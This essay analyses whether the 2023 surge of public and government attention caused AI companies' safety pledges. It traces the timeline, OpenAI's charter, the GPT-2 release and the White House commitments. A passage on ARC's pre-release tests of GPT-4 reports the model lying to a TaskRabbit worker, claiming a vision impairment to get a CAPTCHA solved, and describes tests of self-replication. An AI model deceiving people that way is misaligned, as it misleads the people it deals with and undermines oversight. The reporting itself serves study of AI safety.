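# Did the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk cause the AI companies' safety pledges?

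## The 2023 surge of attention and what would show that it caused the pledges

In 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems made several public safety promises that no law required. Seven of them promised the White House that they would test their products for dangers before release, with help from outside experts. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future systems. Anthropic, and later other companies, published policies that tie the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards.

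The companies made their promises during a steep rise in public, press and government attention to the risks of AI. This rise, "the 2023 surge", began when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and lasted to the end of 2023. The surge may have caused the promises, with public worry leading politicians to call the companies in and the companies making promises in response. But the models were also improving quickly in those months, some of the companies had founders who had worried about AI for years, and the companies watched each other closely. Any of these could also have produced promises in 2023.

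A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the most capable level of its time. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run models. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and whoever has them can run it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces when it is made. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks usually contain if-then commitments, which require a particular safeguard if a model has a particular capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP.

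### How the surge unfolded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), described GPT-4 in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* as the company's most advanced system.

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter eventually drew almost 32,000 signatures, but no leading lab paused. It also asked labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits. This request was much closer to what the companies later did.

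Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview that DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported, he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away.

Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. They discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and protection against attackers, according to the White House (2023) readout. President Biden dropped by to tell the executives that they had to make sure products were safe before release. Harris (2023) then gave the administration's view in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*. The American Bazaar's *Harris shares concerns about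 the risks associated with AI* reports, most relevantly here, that she and Biden would advance "potential new regulations", support new legislation, and expect follow-up from the companies within weeks.

On 16 May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*). He also asked for regulation, including licensing and testing requirements before companies release models (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

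Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign. Because the heads of three leading labs helped raise the alarm, it is harder to treat the surge as something that came from outside the companies.

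The year's last big event was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration on the risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). On the second day, a smaller group of governments discussed safety testing with leaders of the main AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists these leaders.

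Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles about AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although their abstract reports a tenfold rise. The share of articles with some language of danger rose much less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Television coverage also increased, with nearly daily stories about chatbots from early 2023, according to a count by the Columbia Journalism Review.

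The public also became more worried about AI. In a survey of 11,201 American adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI, up from 38% in December 2022. The 2021 figure was 37%, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research: Americans Feel More Concerned Than Excited About AI* (2023), so almost all of the rise since 2021 came in those eight months. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by only 7 points, to 33%. Pew ran the survey from 31 July to 6 August 2023, after the White House commitments, so it can't show whether opinion shifted before the companies made their pledges. A poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, suggests that worry was already high by then, but it has no earlier figure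 for comparison.

### The pledges on the same calendar

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI promises 20% of the compute it has secured so far to "superalignment", research on controlling AI much smarter than people.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies accept the White House voluntary commitments. By the end of the year there are 15, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).
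- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its RSP, the date in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).
- October 2023: Seven companies publish safety policies for the Bletchley summit, which the UK government lists on one page.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework.
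- 21 May 2024: Companies at the AI summit in Seoul sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a document that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates to that day. They promise to publish frameworks of their own.
- February 2025: The Paris AI summit, the deadline for that promise. Meta, Amazon and several others publish around this time.

Half of these entries belong to events that governments organized, and Google DeepMind's framework came out four days before another such event. OpenAI's superalignment pledge came 16 days before the White House commitments, and Anthropic's RSP came six weeks before Bletchley. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out more than six weeks after Bletchley. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of which announced theirs in 2025, at least a year after the surge as defined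 here had ended.

### What "caused" means

The surge was a cause of a company's pledge if, without the surge, the company would not have made the pledge at about that time (within six months, say) and in about that form. This is a counterfactual test that removes only the rise in public, press and government attention and leaves everything else the same.

The surge could have affected whether a company made a pledge at all, when it made it, and how strict it was, and the answer may differ for each. For example, a company might have had a policy half written for its own reasons, then published it in October because a summit opened in November, and made one clause stricter because officials would read it. The surge would then explain the date and the clause but not the existence of the policy. I suspect much of the disagreement about 2023 is between people who are thinking about different effects.

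It is hard to imagine removing the attention while leaving everything else alone, because ChatGPT both advanced the technology and drew the public's attention to it. The most sensible counterfactual is probably one in which the labs build the same models but keep them private for longer. This is plausible because Anthropic did something similar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Had OpenAI made the same choice, strong models would have existed for a while with far fewer people watching.

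The test is also known to fail when two things were each enough to bring about a pledge. Removing either one changes nothing, so the test counts neither as a cause. Where that looks likely, it is fair to conclude that the surge was sufficient but not necessary for the pledge. This is weaker than saying the surge caused the pledge, but much stronger than saying it was irrelevant.

### Five explanations

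Public pressure is concern that people express in polls, press coverage, open letters and campaigns. Government pressure is a request from officials, or actual or threatened investigation and regulation. In 2023 public pressure reached the companies mostly through government. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that a panic among teachers about homework had widened into worries about falsehoods, copyright and jobs, and that those worries brought Altman and other executives to the White House. The case for this explanation rests on how closely the companies' promises match what officials requested. In May officials raised openness, evaluation and security. Eleven weeks later the companies promised to report flaws publicly, bring independent experts into their security testing and set up ways of reporting vulnerabilities (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with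 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, Associated Press). A shared fear of catastrophe can't easily explain why Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, accepted the same list as Anthropic.

Pre-emption means adopting voluntary rules to avoid or soften binding ones. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* that established firms like such arrangements because they expect the rules to favor them. Binding rules were under discussion at the time. Harris had spoken of new regulations, and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said on the day of the commitments that legislation was needed as well. An obvious objection is that Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were asking for licensing, and companies that fear regulation don't usually request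 it. Defenders of the pre-emption account reply that big companies can afford a licensing regime that small rivals can't, a worry that O'Brien and Miller also heard from upstart competitors. I think a better objection is that the threat of US regulation was weak. In May, Fortune saw no immediate sign of sweeping rules from Congress, though European lawmakers were further along. A less cynical version of the account is that a company expects the law to require a safety framework and prepares early. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) covers both possibilities. It lists preparation for regulation among the reasons to grade frameworks, and it warns of "safety washing", in which companies make their frameworks out to be better than they are.

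The third account is that the pledges came from inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had founders who talked about the dangers of AI from the start, and they hired people who shared that concern. In his testimony, Altman pointed to OpenAI's charter and to more than six months of testing before GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the testing began before ChatGPT came out. Amodei told the Bletchley summit that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time for three months on the RSP, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). Anthropic (2026) has since described the policy as a "forcing function" on itself, a way to make safeguards a condition of launching models. All of this is the companies' testimony about their own motives. The time Amodei spent shows that the company took the work seriously, but if those three months came just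 before the policy was published, they fell in the middle of the surge and don't show what prompted the effort.

Advances in the models pose the most serious challenge to the other explanations, because they could have caused both the surge and the pledges. Amodei gave them as the reason for the RSP. He said that compute was growing eightfold a year and nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular dangerous skill, so a company needed regular tests and a plan for responding to a positive result. Hinton spoke out for much the same reason. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 alarmed people in the labs for the same reason that ChatGPT alarmed people outside them, and the two groups' reactions would look connected even if neither group had influenced the other.

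Imitation between companies can explain the later pledges of a kind, but not the first. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its policy and improve on it, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong that is otherwise critical of how Anthropic presented the policy, calls it a likely "substantial catalyst". But Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became the independent group METR in late 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* likewise traces the concept to its own work that year, so companies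 may have been copying that work rather than each other. They may also have been responding to a common request, since METR notes that sixteen of them agreed at Seoul to publish frameworks. If the surge produced the first policy and rivals copied it, the surge is also a cause of the copies.

The explanations lead to different expectations, and the individual pledges can be checked against them.

| If the main cause was... | Timing | Wording | Who goes first | When attention falls |
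| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public pressure | Soon after a peak in coverage or an official request | Matches popular worries and officials' lists | The most visible companies, whatever their founders believe | Promises lapse, at many companies at about the same time |
| Pre-emption | When a law looks likely but is not yet final | Like the expected law, with looser duties and no penalties | Large firms with the most to lose from a strict law | Nothing, until the threat of law fades too; then promises weaken |
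| Founders and safety staff | Drafts and similar practices exist before November 2022 | Technical, about catastrophes, costly to the company | Labs whose founders set them up with safety in mind | Promises last while those people stay and have power |
| Advance of the models | After a jump in capability, which insiders see first | Thresholds tied to abilities that tests can measure | The labs with the strongest models | Promises hold or tighten as models improve |
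| Imitation | In a cluster, some months after a first mover | Borrowed structure and terms | No prediction for the first; close rivals come next | Companies keep or loosen promises when the leader does |

Timing is the weakest of the four tests, because a pledge from the second half of 2023 fits almost any of these accounts. It is useful mainly when there is a dated draft or a letter from a minister.

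The wording of the pledges is more informative, because the public and the labs were worried about somewhat different things. In the sample of danger sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues read by hand, the share in which AI itself was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. The growth came mostly from fraud, cheating and other specific abuses, along with threats too vague to classify. Nothing in that coverage would lead a company to write a policy about bioweapons tests and the theft of model weights, though it could lead one to promise watermarks on fake images. But the sample leaves out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which officials are more likely to read than the *Daily Mirror*, and the extinction statement had brought catastrophic risk to governments' attention by June. Technical wording is therefore evidence against pressure from the general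 public as the cause, and weaker evidence against pressure from officials.

The test in the last column is less conclusive than people often assume. When a company drops a promise after pressure fades, the lost pressure may be the reason, but the promise may also have become expensive to keep, or the person who cared about it may have left. A promise can also outlive its original cause if a legislature turns it into law. A broken promise is evidence for pressure only if the company broke it when attention fell, and the evidence is stronger if companies with little else in common did the same.

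What the labs promised before November 2022 may be better evidence of what they would have pledged without the surge. They already had capable models and safety staff then, and far fewer people were paying attention to them.

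## Safety promises and safety staff in the labs before ChatGPT

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab and published a short charter. The charter defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

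This "assist clause" is a clear example of insiders producing a safety promise on their own. There is no record of any official or campaign asking for it. OpenAI wrote that the charter reflected two years of work on its strategy, with feedback from people inside and outside the organization. Dario Amodei, who led research there and later co-founded Anthropic, seems to have been the clause's main champion. His private notes show him arguing for it, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

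It would also be hard to say what would have counted as breaking the clause. OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The only trigger it suggested was that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would make that forecast about another group's research, so it could avoid stepping aside by estimating the chance at 50% or less. The clause also covered only a rival's progress. Nothing in the charter committed OpenAI to stop if its own model turned out to be dangerous, and OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

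In 2019, while Microsoft was negotiating an investment in OpenAI, Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, according to a New Yorker report by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange.

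Much of this comes from the notes and memory of a man who now runs OpenAI's closest rival. Even if every detail is right, 80% seems too high. A veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from sharing research with a safer project or from ceasing to train competing models. But it did let Microsoft block a merger, the fullest kind of help. The contract was private and the charter's text did not change, so anyone reading the charter in 2020 would have thought the promise was intact.

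OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the features of the company's structure meant to give it good incentives. OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. The idea apparently arose from the crisis over Altman's leadership, not from any estimate of how near Anthropic was to AGI. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz point out that this was arguably the moment the charter had described, but OpenAI kept competing.

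Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the clause out. He wrote that OpenAI now expects periods in which it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he didn't say what would start such a period. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had already removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the new document to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a reasonable guess about the company's intentions, although its website still carried the 2018 charter, including the clause, in June 2026.

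### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI also predicted in the charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. It acted on this ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the trained model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the charter's prediction and warned that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. OpenAI gave researchers a version about a twelfth of the size.

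The larger versions followed over nine months, with a 355-million-parameter model in May, a 774-million-parameter model in August, and finally the full model (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI used the gaps to have outside groups study the risks. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the models' text, and the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and other causes. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no serious attempts. It suspected that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted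 the discussion.

OpenAI wasn't giving in to demands for caution when it withheld the model. Some of the pressure was to release it. Critics told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model was pointless because others had already replicated it. Some people praised the company for starting a discussion about publication norms.

A few other labs did similar things, with no minister or summit involved. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in stages. Hugging Face, an AI company, kept some internal models private. A student in Munich planned to publish his replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two graduates of Brown University built a similar model and did publish it, partly to show how easy it was. Evidently, a practice could spread by imitation among people who already shared a worry, but imitation couldn't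 enforce it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that when Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator in 2022, the weights leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI followed its announced plan, reporting back after six months and finishing the schedule even though others had released larger models by then. But it never said what would have made it stop. In its May 2019 update, it listed factors it was weighing, such as how easily people could use each model, how soon others would replicate it and what misuse had turned up. It set no threshold for any of them, so nobody outside the company could have argued that the August release broke the plan. Altman now calls the original worry misplaced. He credits the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them.

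### The founding of Anthropic and the first Claude

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. He explained why at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025. In 2019 and 2020, the group had measured how models improved with more compute and data. The training runs cost $1,000 to $10,000, and the group expected the trend to continue up to runs costing billions. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this forecast but did not seem to take seriously the need to build such systems carefully. He declined to give details.

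This means the founders were alarmed at least two years before ChatGPT. It also makes two of the explanations for the 2023 pledges harder to separate. The founders cared about safety, but they left because their work on the technology had given them evidence about where it was going.

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude for about six months is the best sign that it would give up revenue for caution. The company could have had ChatGPT's success, and Amodei thinks waiting cost it commercially. He also pointed to a team that spent about four years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with no commercial return.

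Still, he told the Claude story more than two years afterward, when an interviewer asked him to answer cynics who thought the company's mission was marketing. Anthropic had made no public promise to delay, so outsiders could not hold it to one. Even sincere restraint of this kind depends on what competitors do. Once OpenAI had started a race, the wish not to start one was no longer a reason to wait, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

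### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and began recruiting outside experts that month to attack and probe the model. More than 50 people took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education.

ARC Evals, one of the outside groups, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. OpenAI gives no separate starting date for these tests, but the team had worked on this kind of testing since at least the summer of 2022, according to *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with its leader, Beth Barnes.

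The testers told the model which tools it could use, gave it a goal, such as using a credit card to set up a server and run a copy of itself on it, and watched where it failed. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person did the browsing, following commands such as "click on this". Sometimes the testers had the model propose several next steps and picked the best one. They also corrected some mistakes to see whether the model would then succeed or fail again for a deeper reason. In one test, GPT-4 needed a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

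ARC's preliminary conclusion was that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate by itself. The testers couldn't train the model further on the tasks, which might have made it more capable, and their hand corrections were a rough substitute.

ARC's test of GPT-4 came closer to the safety frameworks of 2023 than anything else the labs did before the surge. ARC, an outside group, tested the model for a named dangerous ability before its release. But OpenAI had published no rule about what it would do if ARC found that GPT-4 could replicate, so the second half of an if-then commitment was missing. In June 2023 Barnes was still working out how a threshold would operate. Her team's provisional threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted, and she thought labs should have to pass such a test before training much larger models as well as before releasing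 them.

The internal rules the companies did have were easy to skip. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft released an early version of the chatbot in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention the release to OpenAI's board during hours of briefing. A board member learned of it when an employee took her aside.

### What gave staff their leverage

Companies needed to hire people who worried about AI, so they had a practical reason to make them promises. Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join, according to Farrow and Marantz. When executives discussed getting governments to bid against each other to fund the lab, several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the idea. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, says he wasn't serious about it. Page Hedley, who advised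 OpenAI on policy and ethics, thought Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, later called the 2023 pledge of compute "a pretty effective retention tool".

If Hedley and Leike are right, researchers' fears can lead a company to make a promise even if its leaders don't share them, because the researchers can leave. This makes the insider explanation more plausible for a company like OpenAI, whose leaders' motives are in dispute. It also suggests why such promises can be empty, since a promise helps with recruitment as soon as the company makes it, while the sacrifices needed to keep it come later.

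Pressure from organized staff led Google to pledge in 2018 not to build AI weapons. The company had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, in 2017. In the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out several pursuits, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Staff got less than they had asked for, because Google kept the right to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

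Employees started the protest, though newspaper coverage and support from outside academics added some pressure. Google made the promise about two months after the employees' letter became public, when no legislature was threatening it with a law on the subject. Unlike the assist clause and the GPT-2 plan, the pledge named a use that an outsider could at least recognize. Staff could evidently win a specific promise without anything like the attention of 2023.

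Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Public attention can't easily explain this reversal, because AI got far more attention in 2025 than in 2018. Google's staff may have lost power in the meantime. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of workers who had protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. But OpenAI also removed its explicit bans on military uses in 2024, as Goldman (2026) noted in Fortune, and it had faced no comparable revolt over military work. A growing military market and pressure from competitors would explain both changes.

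### Why the labs had not written down a threshold

None of the promises about dangerous AI systems named a capability threshold. The labs may have been worried but faced no outside demand to be specific until the surge created it. Alternatively, there may have been little to be specific about. Amodei recalled that models in 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and as late as June 2023 Barnes did not consider models smaller than GPT-4 a concern. A company that promised in 2020 to secure its weights once a model could copy itself would have had no model close to doing so and no good way to test for it. The outside demand and the first serious tests both arrived between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2023, so the absence of thresholds before then is weak evidence for either explanation.

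Anthropic's record slightly favors the explanation that public attention caused the pledges. Its founders had left their jobs over safety, and by 2022 they had a model that they kept private because it worried them. If conviction were enough to produce a published policy, Anthropic should have published one early. But its first published rule for when it would hold a model back came in September 2023, more than two and a half years after the founders left OpenAI. A defender of the insider explanation can answer that Anthropic took the idea from ARC, which was still drafting its standards in June 2023, and that adopting it within a few months was fast.

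The labs therefore already had the people who would write the 2023 policies, and the idea of testing models for dangerous abilities before release, before the public was paying attention. But they had not published policies that an outsider could use to show that a company had broken its word on catastrophic risk. Without the surge, the labs would probably have kept testing models and sometimes delaying them, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2022, but it is much less clear that they would have told anyone in advance what result would make them stop.

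## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the same eight safety promises at the White House. Leading AI companies had never made major commitments to a government before. Officials talked to reporters during the work and gave long interviews afterward, so the evidence about the pledge's origins is unusually good.

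### From the May meeting to the July announcement

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, led the administration's work on AI. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed published the week Biden signed his executive order on AI, reports that in early 2021 he wrote a list of technology policy problems for a new colleague, with AI as the last item. It also reports that by the autumn of 2023 he was chairing a White House meeting on AI scheduled three times a week.

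Reed already regarded Washington's handling of social media as a failure. He had worked for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and had argued for repealing the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. In 2022 he watched Congress fail to pass a privacy bill. In the spring of 2023, he met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up. They warned him that AI tools would soon exploit holes in code instantly and mimic a voice from three seconds of speech, and he was starting to think the public wasn't frightened enough.

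Biden seems to have reacted mostly to the technology itself. Aides regularly showed him demonstrations, according to Axios (2023). He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and Reed told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Fortune, 2023).

At the meeting on 4 May, officials told the four chief executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request, according to the official fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). By 9 June the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was telling a podcast that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now" (Bloomberg Law, *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says*, 2023). Reed's office drafted the commitments with the companies,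 and the administration consulted 20 other governments. The work took eleven weeks instead of a month. Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which are not on the White House list of participants in the May meeting, joined during that time.

The people involved agree that the White House started the process. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that Biden and Harris brought the chief executives in to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes a process "coordinated by the White House". The companies helped with the wording, but officials made the request and set the timetable.

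Officials asked for promises because they could get them quickly. Zients worried that regulation would move too slowly, and told Axios that the lesson of social media was "we cannot chase this technology". The final text includes both areas of danger he named: national security (including biological weapons and cyberattacks), and scams, privacy and discrimination.

### What the companies promised

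The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first item is about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do | How new it was in July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Test major new models, with outside experts, for help with weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias | OpenAI had done most of this with GPT-4 |
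| Information sharing | Work toward sharing news of risks with each other and with governments, through a forum | Largely new as a standing arrangement |
| Security of weights | Limit access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats | Companies already had a commercial reason to do it |
| Outside reporting of flaws | Offer rewards to people who report weaknesses, including unsafe behavior | Rewards for security bugs were common, rewards for unsafe model behavior less so |
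| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI audio and images, and tools to check them | Mostly a promise of future work |
| Public reports | Publish capabilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks of significant new models | OpenAI had published such a report on GPT-4 in March |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children, support trust and safety teams | The labs already did such research, and the wording is very general |
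| Society's great challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change | Close to ordinary business |

Experts told the New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments. The Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator". *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the same period, likewise said that the companies may already have been following most of the list. That is a fair description of OpenAI but probably too generous to some of the others, since Meta still did not test specifically for self-replication a year later.

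The wording mixes voters' worries, such as bias and the protection of children, with the vocabulary of AI safety researchers, such as self-replication and "interpretability". But some of the public's most common complaints are missing. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that the companies promised nothing about disclosing their training data, paying the creators of copyrighted work or protecting jobs. The list looks like the result of officials and labs negotiating over what both could accept, since one written to calm the public would surely have mentioned jobs.

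The list also lacks the second half of an if-then commitment. The companies agreed to test for dangerous abilities and to report on the tests they used to judge a model's "fitness for deployment", but they did not say what result would make a model unfit. A company could find that its model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, publish a summary of the finding, release the model anyway and still have complied with the list's wording.

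The promise to share information quickly produced an institution. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. Malware News dates the announcement to 26 July, five days after the White House event. Companies rarely set up a joint organization in five days, so the four had probably been planning it while they negotiated a text that obliged them to "establish or join a forum". Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has since published technical reports meant in part to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, as Jennifer Wang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

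### Which models the promises covered, and for how long

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the duties to test and report did not apply to any product on the market when the companies signed. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models one of the announcement's notable features.

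The limit makes sense because new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models, and a rule that covered every model would spend a lot of effort on weak ones. But the word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, every later model stronger than GPT-4 is covered, and several companies had one by the end of 2024. If the frontier moves as the technology improves, only a model stronger than all earlier ones is covered, and a company that always stayed one step behind the leader would never have to test anything.

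The drafters changed the July scope in September, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed. Most of these companies had no models near the frontier, so the July wording would have required almost nothing of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered any model more powerful than the same company's previous best. The duties also became looser. Companies now had to give attention to weapons, hacking and self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and could share information in ways consistent with their contracts.

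In July the companies also stated that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments have no expiry date, so a signatory cannot say that its promise ran out. But an intention is weaker than an undertaking, and the drafters never specified whose regulations would count. A federal law presumably would, but it is much less clear whether a state or European law would, or whether a law on testing would release a company from its promise about watermarks.

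The administration's plans explain the clause well enough. In the July document, officials described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". Companies hoping to avoid binding rules would have had no obvious reason to propose that language, but they had no strong reason to oppose it either, since it gave them a way out of the commitments.

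### Why the companies agreed

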